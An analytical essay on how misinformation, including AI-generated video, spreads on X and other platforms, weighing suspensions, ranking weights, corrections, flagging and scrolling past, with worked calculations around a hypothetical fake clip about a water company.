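Twitter stopped enforcing its medical misinformation rules on November 23, 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and it reinstated Trump's account the same month. Fernández, a government affairs executive at X, confirmed in a 2026 letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren that the company had settled legal claims by Trump, the writer Naomi Wolf and others over restrictions that Twitter had imposed on their accounts before the takeover.

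X still suspends huge numbers of accounts. It suspended 5.3 million in the first half of 2024 for offenses such as harassment and posting child sexual exploitation material, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's X says it's policing harmful content* (2024). It also told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for platform manipulation and spam, as Cluley (2026) reports in *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*. But rules against spam and fake accounts would miss most of the supersharers of 2020, who were real people retweeting manually.

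In March 2026, X introduced a rule against posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without labeling them as such. Violators lose their share of X's advertising revenue for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose it permanently. They can keep posting, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out. The rule doesn't apply to accounts outside the payment program, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). The water clip would not violate the rule.

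### Errors, free speech and replacement accounts

Platforms can ban the wrong people. X's *Global Transparency Report* (2024) acknowledges that its enforcement figures may include false positives. If 1 percent of the 5.3 million suspensions X made in six months were mistakes, it wrongly suspended 53,000 accounts.

About 13 of the 16 or so political links that the average supersharer posted each day led to ordinary news sites. If a third of the rest repeated a documented falsehood, as in the researchers' check, banning even a correctly identified supersharer would block all of a registered voter's political posts to stop roughly one such link a day. This would seriously restrict free expression, particularly if the platform bans people during an election campaign.

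Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that if Twitter had suspended the supersharers of August 2020 at the time, the sample would have posted 66.8 percent fewer links to fake news sites from September to November. This estimate assumes that none of the 1,639 suspended people would have opened another account and that nobody else would have posted more to fill the gap. It also leaves out any drop in sharing among the supersharers' followers, which would have made the reduction larger.

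A daily limit on retweets would let supersharers keep their accounts. A limit of 50 would have restricted 87.7 percent of supersharers at some point in the four months, but fewer than 1 percent of ordinary users. It would have blocked 42.4 percent of the supersharers' fake news and 45.6 percent of their other news, reducing the total without lowering the proportion that was fake. It would also have restricted nearly half of the people who shared the most political news from ordinary sites. A limit of 200 would have affected far fewer of these people but blocked only 12.5 percent of the supersharers' fake news.

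Banned users can also move to another platform. Manoel Ribeiro, who researches content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that other studies had found users moving to services such as Telegram and Gab, where an increase in misinformation might offset the reduction on Twitter. Buntain and Snegovaya found little sign of this movement. Only 23 people in their sample linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler after the ban, up from 16 before. But they were looking at tweets, and people who had left Twitter for Gab would no longer have been tweeting links to it. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts they had originally tracked were inactive, and conservatives' accounts were more likely to be inactive.

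## Is silence better than replying, correcting or reporting?

People who see a false post and don't share it can still argue with it, correct the person who posted it or report it to the platform. The usual advice is to scroll past, because most other reactions may raise the post's ranking.

### What X's feed does with a reaction

Unlike most large platforms, X publishes the weights its ranking formula applies to each predicted reaction. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists most of the values below, taken from the code X released in early December 2026. The weights for an ordinary reply and for viewing time come from a somewhat older release, which JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes.

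| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, when the viewer and the poster follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and JOPR points out that the formula doesn't count reports. The weights therefore don't support the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the report weight of 234 by an earlier like weight of 0.5. The report weight is large because reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny.

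Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking the water clip and a 0.5 percent chance of replying, and will watch all forty seconds. The predicted like adds 0.014 to the clip's score, the reply 0.025 and the viewing time 0.16, which is four fifths of the total. JOPR warns against reading the weights as exchange rates between real actions, but someone who watches the whole clip in disbelief may well help it more than someone who likes it and moves on.

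The same arithmetic suggests that tapping "not interested" is better than doing nothing. A predicted chance of 0.36 percent that the viewer will tap the button would cancel the other three terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar point about Twitter's 2023 code, which also gave negative feedback a high weight. The weights alone don't show how much one person's tap changes the predictions for other people.

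An angry reply can count in a post's favor. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in their "For You" feeds with those from accounts they followed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values, and users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. X has started to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies don't count for those posts. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is fully in force, and the water clip doesn't ask for replies.

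Early reactions probably matter most. According to Mick, X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers, but only during the first two hours or the first 200 views, and early likes help decide which posts are tested. The first like and the 32nd each give a post another way to reach strangers. The account that posted the water clip has 300 followers, so a few dozen likes on Monday morning could spread the clip further than hundreds on Tuesday.

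These details change quickly. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in the 2023 weights that Social Media Today listed, compared with 10 times in the release that JOPR examined. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. The published code may also not be the whole system, since Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes the role of X's AI model, Grok, in choosing posts as unclear.

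### The case for saying nothing

The argument for silence is older than these formulas and was aimed at journalists. Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, studied how reporters covered far-right trolls and found that even critical stories gave the trolls the audience they wanted. She suggests that reporters leave a story alone until it reaches a tipping point, when it has spread beyond the community where it began. Earlier coverage introduces the story to new people, but once it has spread that far, ignoring it leaves it unanswered.

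Donovan and boyd, in *Stop the Presses?*, call the practice strategic silence. They draw on cases in which editors chose to limit coverage, such as suicides, where prominent stories can prompt imitation. They don't recommend silence as a general rule, but want editors to think about what they amplify and to give more space to information the public needs.

An ordinary user has a much smaller audience than a newspaper, so less is at stake each time, but the same tipping point applies. Quoting the water clip to mock it shows it to the user's own followers, just as reposting it would.

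In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2023) focus instead on the reader's own attention. They argue that people have too little time to examine everything they see, so they need to be good at choosing what to ignore. One technique is to arrange one's surroundings so that low-quality material turns up less often, for example by removing an app from the phone. Another is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to look up who is behind it before spending time on the content. They also repeat the old advice not to feed trolls.

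Lateral reading matters because someone who ignores a post without checking it may be ignoring a true one. If Ana searched for the water company's website before reacting, she would probably find out within a minute whether it had announced anything.

### What corrections achieve

If nobody answers a false post, people who see it later may take the silence as a sign that it is true. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested how much an ordinary user's comment helps. In March 2021 they showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw short comments from other users debunking four of the false posts. Others saw the same comments with a preview of a news organization's fact-check. Participants rated each claim's accuracy and their willingness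 to share the post on a scale from 0 to 3.

The comments lowered belief in the false posts and willingness to share them by 1 to 8 percent in the United Kingdom, 6 to 11 percent in Brazil and 5 to 12 percent in India. Only two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, both in India for comments with a link. Across the three countries, adding a link made no significant difference.

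All twelve estimates point in the right direction, so the corrections most likely had a real but small effect that 1,000 people per country were too few to measure precisely. British participants hardly believed the claims to begin with (about 0.85 out of 3, judging from the published percentages), which left little to correct. The comments were also very short, and participants couldn't open the links. Corrections did not make people more doubtful of the true posts or of the uncorrected false ones.

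That experiment measured onlookers, while *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) looked at the person being corrected. The researchers publicly replied to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving each a link to a fact-check. Over the next day, these users retweeted news from slightly less reliable and more partisan sites, and used more toxic language in their retweets. The private message that Pennycook and colleagues sent, which accused nobody, had the opposite effect. A public correction from a stranger may make people think about their standing instead of about the truth.

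Corrections from friends seem to work better. *Political Fact-Checking on Twitter* (Margolin, Hannak and Weber, 2018) examined real corrections and found that people were more likely to accept one from a mutual follower than from a stranger. Part of this may be selection, since people probably correct the friends they expect to listen. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found that Facebook users were more likely to delete a rumor they had reshared if somebody commented with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. But widely reshared rumors kept spreading even as they collected hundreds of such comments.

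Whether a public correction does more good than harm depends on how many readers have already seen the falsehood. Suppose a woman quotes the water clip with a correction that makes people a tenth less likely to believe it. Among followers who had already seen the clip, she removes one believer in ten. Among the rest, she creates nine believers for every ten that the clip alone would have created. She therefore does more good than harm only if more than nine in ten of her followers had already seen it. If the correction halves belief, the threshold falls to half. She can quote the clip before that point without doing net harm if many of the others would have seen it anyway, and she avoids the problem if she posts the correct information without the clip.

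A reply may raise a clip's ranking, though it doesn't show the clip to anyone directly. If one viewer in ten opens the replies, and the correction makes those viewers a tenth less likely to believe the clip, total belief falls by 1 percent. The reply then does net harm if it increases the clip's reach by slightly more than 1 percent. One more reply on a post that already has thousands is unlikely to do that, but the third reply on a new post might. Replying to a friend is more likely to help, because X now gives replies more prominence under friends' posts, according to Moon (2026), *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

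### Reports, and showing people that others held back

A report, or flag, alerts the platform without adding a public reply. *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media* (Lazard, Lake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people flag more when they know others have done so. The study showed 1,051 Americans two invented posts, one promoting the fruit soursop as a cancer cure. About half saw a notice that a certain number of people had flagged the post as false and potentially harmful, and learned that the platform would take it down for review after a few more flags.

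On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to flag rose from 2.00 to 2.93 and the stated likelihood of sharing fell from 1.94 to 1.53. The proportion who would repost it on their profile dropped from 25 to 13 percent. Notices that mentioned 7 or 8 people did not differ significantly in effect from those that mentioned 47 or 48. More participants also said they would comment to disagree, 28 percent compared with 18 percent, which would work against the purpose of the notice on a feed that rewards replies.

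These were only statements of intent. A second experiment, *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation* (Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues, 2026), recorded what people did on a simulated social network. The 294 participants, who had had cancer or cared for someone who had, visited the feed up to five times. They flagged 12 percent of the false posts that carried no notice, 26 percent of those with a plain notice and 38 percent of those with a notice that gave the number of earlier flags. They liked 10 percent of the false posts without a notice and 3 percent or less of those with either notice.

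The notices depend on people having flagged the post. If 12 percent of viewers flag a post, it would collect its first 47 flags after about 400 views. But participants answered questions about flagging after every visit, which must have kept it on their minds. If one viewer in 1,000 flags a post on a real platform, 47 flags would take about 47,000 views. The notices in the experiment also appeared only on false posts, whereas on a real platform fifty people who dislike a true post could get it hidden until somebody reviews it.

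Platforms display how many people liked or shared a post, but not how many saw it and did neither. In *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, Jones (2023) tested the effect of showing users this missing information. A browser extension inserted false COVID-19 tweets and some harmless ones into the Twitter feeds of 1,424 people across three experiments. Some participants saw Twitter's misinformation warning, some saw a message that nearly everybody in their network had seen the tweet without reacting, and some saw both.

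In the first experiment, with 824 people, those who saw both shared or liked about half as many false tweets as the control group, and did not share significantly fewer harmless ones. The later experiments suggested that the message worked when it was about people's own network but not when it was about all Twitter users. There is weak evidence that the message changed what participants thought their contacts would approve of.

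Jones made up the numbers in the messages, always putting the proportion of people who held back from sharing between 95 and 99 percent. Real figures would be higher, since only one in 226 people who saw the widely shared WeChat messages forwarded them. But real figures would be nearly as high for true posts, so showing them on every post might discourage sharing in general.

### What general suspicion costs

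In Jones's first experiment, participants who saw only the warning shared 35 percent fewer false tweets than the control group, but also 54 percent fewer harmless ones. Broad advice to distrust whatever appears online could have the same effect.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that raising trust in reliable news can help more than lowering trust in falsehoods, because most people see far more reliable news. Suppose that 5 of every 100 news posts someone sees are false, and that they believe 30 percent of the false posts and 60 percent of the true ones. Ending their belief in false posts would remove 1.5 false beliefs per 100 posts, while raising their belief in true posts from 60 to 62 percent would add 1.9 true beliefs.

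Advice that makes the same person a tenth less trusting of everything removes 0.15 false beliefs and 5.7 true ones. It is worth giving only if avoiding one false belief matters at least 38 times as much as holding one true one. Some false beliefs can matter that much, such as the belief that soursop cures cancer, but the advice isn't worth giving for news in general. It is easier to justify for people whose feeds contain much more misinformation than average.

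Realistic fakes can also lead people who know about them to doubt genuine footage. In *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, a UC Davis magazine article (Russell, 2026), the communication researcher Cuihua Shen compares the problem to pollution. Shen argues that believing one's eyes used to save effort, and that making skepticism the default shifts the burden of misinformation from platforms to individuals. Shen's team also examined over 28,000 AI-generated Instagram pictures and reports that implausible bodies, behavior or settings gave away even the most lifelike. Looking for such signs may not help with a clip of an official talking at a desk, which need not show anything implausible. Checking the source takes less effort than studying the picture, and it can also confirm that something is true.

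### From the first hour to the aftermath

If the water clip turns up on X in its first hours, the best response is to stop watching, look for the story on the company's website, and then tap "not interested" or report the clip. A reply or quote at this stage could bring it new viewers.

On WhatsApp, a reply can't improve the clip's ranking, and a correction in a neighborhood group reaches only people who can already see the clip, so silence has no advantage. If Ana posted it, messaging her privately first would spare her embarrassment and might persuade her to delete it, but the group still needs to hear that it is false.

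Once most of the town has seen the clip, ignoring it protects hardly anybody. A user can then post what the company's tests found, ideally without the video, or propose a community note, a correction that X shows under a post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Arguing with strangers who have shared the clip is probably the least useful response, given what happened to the 2,000 Twitter users.

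Someone who has shared the clip can delete the post, which removes it for followers who haven't seen it yet. People who have seen it won't notice the deletion, so they need a second message saying the clip was fake.

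## How does AI-generated misinformation spread, and how much depends on users passing it on?

Most experiments on restraint use false headlines or count links to unreliable websites. A synthetic clip may have neither, because its maker can upload it straight to the platform. Links are also now rare in what people see on Facebook. Posts with links received fewer than 13 percent of News Feed views in 2021, according to Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), and 1.1 percent in the United States from April to June 2026, according to Meta. Researchers who study AI-generated misinformation therefore have to look for the posts directly, and the largest studies start from posts that users have flagged.

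### How common it is

AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). The charity suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. Fact-checkers choose what to check, though, so the quarter doesn't measure AI's share of all misinformation.

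Many pieces of AI-generated misinformation are probably harmless. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 46 could do substantive harm, for example through fraud or social unrest, and that the other 66 could do little or none. They describe the sample as a snapshot.

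The largest collection of flagged posts is CONVEX, which Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) present in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. Each of its roughly 152,000 entries pairs a post on X with a community note that calls the post misleading and mentions an image or video. The notes date from January 2021 to January 2026. Keyword rules and an AI model sorted the entries into three main types:

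- miscaptioned, meaning a genuine picture or video with a false description (60.2 percent of image entries and 75.6 percent of video entries);
- edited (23.3 and 9.3 percent);
- AI-generated (16.3 and 12.8 percent).

Old footage with a new caption is still much more common than synthetic content, at least among posts that people flag. But the number of AI-generated entries has grown steadily, with a jump in videos after the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. When the researchers checked 600 entries by hand, they agreed with 91 percent of the AI labels on images and 87 percent on videos.

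*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) found a lower share than CONVEX in an earlier dataset, classifying 7.3 percent of 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 as AI-generated. That dataset included posts without pictures, and the paper's figures imply a share of about 9 percent among posts with an image or video. The rest of the difference may be due to growth in the share during 2025, but the two datasets also had different standards for inclusion. The paper kept only posts with a note that raters had found helpful, while a single contributor's opinion was enough for CONVEX.

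### More likes, and somewhat more reposts

Chrysidis and colleagues call a post viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent of that month's flagged images or videos. They divide each type's share of viral posts by its share of all flagged posts. This ratio averaged 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos, compared with 1.02 and 1.13 for edited content and 0.91 and 0.97 for miscaptioned content. At a ratio of 1.56, if 16 of every 100 flagged images were AI-generated, about 25 of every 100 viral ones would be.

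These ratios depend on very few posts. One percent of 66,135 image entries is about 20 a month over the 33 months of the analysis. About three of those 20 would be AI-generated if AI images did no better than others, and the ratio of 1.56 means that about five were. For videos, the excess is about one post a month. The averages are above 1 in most months, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

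The definition also favors posts that get many likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, likes outnumber reposts by seven to one, so a total of likes, reposts and replies probably consists mostly of likes. Many likes don't guarantee a large audience. In 2021 Facebook pointed out that its most widely seen posts were not necessarily the ones that drew the most engagement.

To compare kinds of engagement, Chrysidis and colleagues calculate an index for each post:

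E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2z(likes)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of the count (plus one) is above or below that month's average. A post that is one standard deviation above average for likes, and average for reposts and replies, has an E of −2. AI-generated posts had a lower median E than miscaptioned ones, for both images and videos, so they drew more likes relative to reposts and replies. Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that "passive engagement" mainly drives the spread of AI-generated content.

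In that conclusion, "passive" refers to likes, and the index leaves out views and viewing time. A like spreads a post only if the ranking system responds to it. A low E doesn't show that people seldom repost AI-generated content, because the index adds reposts and replies together. A post with reposts one standard deviation above average, replies one below and average likes has an E of 0, the same as a post that is average on all three measures. AI-generated posts may score low simply because people argue about them less.

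Drolsbach and colleagues counted reposts separately. The table compares AI-generated posts with other flagged posts, first on average and then in a regression that adjusts for topic, tone, media type, account size and age, and several other factors.

| AI-generated posts compared with other flagged posts | Average | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times X showed the post) | +40.2% | +12.3% |
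| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

People repost AI-generated misinformation more than other misinformation, but it also reaches a larger audience, and they repost it less per impression. The 82,076 posts had about 168 billion impressions and 115 million reposts in total. Combining these totals with the average differences between the two groups gives roughly one repost per 1,700 impressions for AI-generated posts and one per 1,400 for the others.

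That difference disappears after adjustment, since reposts and impressions rise by similar amounts. The lower rate of reposting therefore seems to come from what the AI-generated posts are about and who posts them. The AI-generated posts are nearly twice as likely to be entertainment (18.7 percent compared with 9.9) and a third as likely to be about health. People may click "like" on a funny picture without reposting it.

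AI-generated posts also came from smaller accounts, averaging about 596,000 followers compared with 882,000 for other misinformation, though a few enormous accounts inflate both averages. Yet they drew more impressions overall, and about 4.7 per follower compared with 2.3. Even if every follower had seen the average AI-generated post once, about 2.2 million of its 2.8 million impressions would have come from elsewhere. Reposts could account for all of those only if each one produced over 1,300 impressions, which is more than the 1,148 followers of the median supersharer in 2020. A few reposts by huge accounts could make up the difference, but most of it more likely came from recommendations to strangers.

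Drolsbach and colleagues also found that posts from verified accounts got more impressions than comparable posts from other accounts, but fewer reposts and likes. They suspect that X's ranking system boosts verified accounts. If so, a post can reach more people without being shared more.

Their finding that AI-generated misinformation is less believable is weaker. An AI model rated 76.8 percent of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 61.5 percent of the others. But the researchers had told the model that all the posts were misleading, whereas Ana doesn't know that the water clip is misleading when she sees it. A table in the paper's supplement, based on ratings of 3,000 posts, shows the opposite, with 58 percent of AI-generated posts rated believable compared with 31 percent of the others. These ratings can't establish whether AI-generated content fools more people.

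### Images that keep coming back on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, grouped 5,660 posts from five Reddit forums, including r/politics and r/conspiracy, into 1,804 cascades of reposts, mostly by finding posts with the same image. Classifiers marked posts as misinformation, as AI-generated, or as both. Cascades marked as both contained 27.0 posts on average, compared with 5.1 for AI-generated images alone and 2.6 for misinformation alone.

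The tenfold difference between misinformation with and without AI images may come largely from the method. The classifier for misinformation agreed with human judgment on only 79.5 percent of 100 test titles. If it wrongly flags one title in ten, and one flagged post is enough to mark a whole cascade, then a cascade of three posts has a 27 percent chance of being falsely marked, and a cascade of 27 posts has a 94 percent chance. Large cascades would end up in the "both" category because they contain more posts.

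The reported cascade depths are also uninformative. When Reddit didn't record where a repost came from, Chauhan and colleagues linked it to the previous post in time, which turns almost any group of posts into a single chain. As a result, average depth is exactly one less than average size in all three categories.

The order is different for single posts. Misinformation without AI images had the highest average score (upvotes minus downvotes), at about 35,600, compared with 23,000 for posts marked as both misinformation and AI-generated and 1,800 for those marked only as AI-generated. How long the images lasted seems more informative. Cascades marked as both had an average lifespan of 13,848 hours, or about 19 months. An image can return after a year only if somebody posts it again, so restraint in sharing could matter more for such images than for a clip that a feed promotes for two days.

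### Posts that nobody flagged

The figures from X cover only posts that a contributor noticed, recognized as misleading and wrote a note about. People are more likely to notice a post that many others have seen, so flagged posts reach more people than misinformation in general. This selection could also make AI-generated and other posts appear to differ when they don't.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 AI-generated and 1,000 miscaptioned posts, and in each group 100 posts get a million views and 900 get a thousand. Contributors flag every post with a million views, but only one in ten of the less-viewed miscaptioned posts and one in thirty of the less-viewed AI-generated ones. The average flagged AI-generated post then has 46 percent more views than the average flagged miscaptioned post, even though the two groups spread equally well. The gap in Drolsbach and colleagues' data is 40 percent.

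Nobody knows whether contributors overlook small AI-generated posts in this way, but contributors are slower to react to AI-generated content. In CONVEX, the median AI-generated video got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. For images, the figures were 11.7 and 9.4 hours. These figures measure when someone first wrote a note, which X shows only later, if at all. Raters agreed on a note somewhat more often for AI-generated videos (36 percent of posts) than for miscaptioned ones (30 percent).

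The best fakes are presumably the least likely to appear in the data. Contributors increasingly cite AI tools as evidence that an image is synthetic, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that these tools are getting worse at detection as image generators improve. RINE, a specialized detector, recognized 74.7 percent of the flagged AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3 percent of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model, fell from 82.2 to 62.2 percent. The tests also included only images that somebody had already identified as AI-generated. The share of AI-generated content in CONVEX is therefore probably too low, especially for recent months.

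The dataset also lacks posts that disappeared before the researchers collected it, according to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*. Even a widely shared fake is missing if the user deleted it after a note exposed it or X suspended the account that posted it.

### Where views come from

Impression counts on X suggest that recommendation matters, but they aren't broken down by source. Better figures exist for other platforms, but they cover all content, not just misinformation.

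In 2021, Facebook reported that 57 percent of the posts people saw came from friends and family. By April to June 2026, posts from friends made up a fifth of views in the US Feed, and recommended posts made up more than a third. The recommended share was slightly lower than the 39.0 percent Meta reported for January to March.

These numbers exclude views outside the Feed, so they leave out most video. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling in Meta's favor by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, gives figures for whole apps. In January 2025, content from friends took up 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of their time on Instagram went to Reels, short videos that all come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. On TikTok, people spent more than 70 percent of their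 time on the "For You" feed, which an algorithm fills according to their interests.

Reshares are harder to separate out. The ruling gives two estimates of friends' posts as a share of Facebook's Feed. One, under 15 percent, covers only original posts. The court thought the other, 25 percent, might also include what friends reshare. If reshares explain the whole difference, they make up roughly a tenth of the Feed.

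The court found that users now post far less in public and mostly share by private message. Public repost counts don't include private messages, so they understate how much people pass things on, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

### What this leaves for restraint

If a false clip on Facebook gets a tenth of its views from friends' reshares, ending all resharing would directly cut its views by a tenth. Persuading one resharer in five to hold back would directly cut them by 2 percent, before counting the reshares further down the chain. Friends supplied far more of what people saw in 2020, when removing reshares from people's feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third. But in private messages, a clip still spreads only when somebody sends it, so holding back there has the same effect as it does on WhatsApp.

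Choosing not to share a post also has an indirect effect, because shares influence what ranking systems recommend. Meta, for example, uses likes and shares to predict what a person will find interesting. But viewing time can also be a signal. In the earlier calculation for X, it made up four fifths of the water clip's score.

Scrolling past a clip can slow its spread much more than watching it without reposting. Suppose that every 1,000 recommended views of a clip produce enough engagement for the system to recommend it 900 more times. The first 1,000 views then lead to 10,000 in total. If one viewer in ten scrolls past immediately, producing no engagement, and recommendations fall in proportion, the 900 becomes 810 and the total drops to about 5,300. If those viewers instead watch and like the clip but don't repost it, and reposts account for a tenth of the signal, the 900 becomes 891 and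 the total is still about 9,200. Real ranking systems don't respond in such exact proportion, and they compare each post with whatever else they could show.

Far more people could also take part by not watching than by not sharing. Users repost once for every 1,460 impressions, so advice not to share applies to fewer than one viewing in a thousand. About one impression in 200 leads to a like, but everyone who sees a video can stop watching it.

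Nobody has shown how to get people to hold back in this way. Accuracy prompts modestly reduce the sharing of falsehoods, but they didn't change what people liked in the survey experiment with a mixed feed. Likes are where AI-generated misinformation gains most over other kinds. The prompt trials on Facebook and Twitter didn't measure viewing time. People who enjoy an absurd AI video without believing it may also see no reason to stop watching.

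Even if Ana wants to help, she can't know that the water company's head never said those things until she has watched some of the forty-second clip. A note probably won't warn her in time, because X tests a small account's post with strangers for two hours at most, and contributors usually take about 11 hours after a post goes up to write a note. But she can stop watching as soon as she is unsure, without deciding whether the clip is real.

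## Can restraint keep up with bots and almost free content?

Individual restraint can reduce sharing only by people who see a false post. It doesn't limit how many false posts others make, and generative AI has made those posts almost free to produce. It doesn't stop bots from sharing them either, because advice doesn't affect bots. More original posts and more automated shares spread a falsehood in much the same way, by showing it to another group of people, some of whom pass it on.

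### How much new content would cancel a gain

The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate from any study. Suppose that each share, whoever makes it, leads to an average of 0.6 further shares by people. This R lies between the two averages that Gleeson and colleagues measured on Twitter, 0.46 and 0.90. By the branching formula, each starting post brings 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 human reshares. A bot's share brings another 1.5 if it reaches as many people as a human's. With N starting posts and B bot shares, the number of human reshares is

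H = (N + B) × R/(1 − R)

If 10 percent of human sharing stops, R falls to 0.54 and the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 1.17, a cut of 22 percent. But if N and B then grow by 28 percent, H returns to its original level. Accuracy prompts achieved a 3.7 percent reduction among recent sharers on Twitter. A reduction of that size lowers the multiplier to 1.37, and about 10 percent more posts cancel the gain.

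Reach falls by less than the number of reshares, because people also see the starting post. If every post has an equal audience, a starting post and its reshares together reach 2.5 audiences, and 10 percent restraint cuts that to 2.17. If a ranking system also shows each starting post to another 2.5 audiences, however many people reshare it, the total falls only from 5 to 4.67, or 6.5 percent.

| Extra starting posts that would cancel the gain | If 10% of human sharing stops | If 3.7% stops |
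|---|---|---|
| Counting human reshares only | 28% | 10% |
| Counting reach, with no recommendation | 15% | 6% |
| Counting reach, with half of it from recommendation | 7% | 3% |

The last row's assumption about recommendations is pessimistic, because ranking systems respond to shares. If recommendations fell in proportion to sharing, the middle row would apply. Every row assumes that new posts are as appealing as old ones, that bots and people have equal audiences, and that new false posts don't take views away from existing ones.

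Assuming that bots have audiences as large as humans' overstates their reach. In the water company example, forty bots repost the clip within minutes. They would account for 60 of its 61.5 human reshares if their audiences were human-sized, but 6 of 7.5 if their audiences were a tenth as large.

Restraint of 10 percent cuts human reshares by 22 percent with or without bots, but it prevents more reshares when bots are present. It prevents an average of 13 reshares with forty bots that have human-sized audiences, compared with a third of a reshare without bots.

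If R is above 1, the bots mainly help start a cascade. Ten early shares are almost always enough at R = 1.5, so forty bots that reach real people would make a large cascade nearly certain before Ana saw the clip. Her decision could then hardly affect whether the clip took off, but a general fall in R would still reduce how many people eventually saw it.

### Whether more false posts mean more viewing

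In the table, reach grows in proportion to supply, so 28 percent more false posts bring 28 percent more reach. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation was already cheap to make and easy to find before generative AI, and most of it went unnoticed. More of it would matter only if some people wanted misinformation and couldn't get it. On this view, reaching people is the hard part, and AI does little to make that easier.

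Simon and colleagues point out that a small, very active group consumes most misinformation. Its members have the same access to misinformation as everyone else, but they are strongly partisan and have little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

Simon and colleagues also argue, correctly, that attention is finite, so extra posts can't all find viewers. But misinformation can still take up a larger share of that attention. In 2020, untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6 percent of the average Facebook feed. If they had doubled their output, and Facebook had filled feeds in proportion to supply, their share would have risen to 5.1 percent without people seeing more posts in total. The argument therefore depends on demand, and holds only if new false posts mainly displace old ones.

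Displacement would change the table's figures a lot. If three quarters of the views that new false posts attract would otherwise have gone to other false posts, canceling a 10 percent cut in human sharing would take 111 percent more starting posts instead of 28 percent. Canceling a 3.7 percent cut would take 38 percent more instead of 10 percent.

The demand argument is more convincing for broad narratives than for particular events. Someone who distrusts the authorities already has plenty to read, and one more article adds little. But Ana's town had no video of the head of the water company confessing until somebody made one. The people it alarmed weren't looking for misinformation, and a ranking system may have shown it to them. Simon and colleagues also note that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

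In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI didn't have the large effects widely predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. One reason is that persuasion is hard with any tool. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. But this evidence is about votes, and people could see far more false posts without changing how they vote.

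Supply has grown. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are using more generative AI and don't always disclose it. The flagged posts in the CONVEX dataset give a rough idea of how much AI could have added to the supply on X. AI-generated items made up 16.3 percent of its image entries. If none of them replaced an older kind of fake, AI raised the number of flagged images by about 19 percent. That increase would cancel the 3.7 percent effect on every measure in the table. It would also cancel the 10 percent effect on reach, but not on human reshares. The current figure is probably higher, because CONVEX goes back to 2021, before image generators were common.

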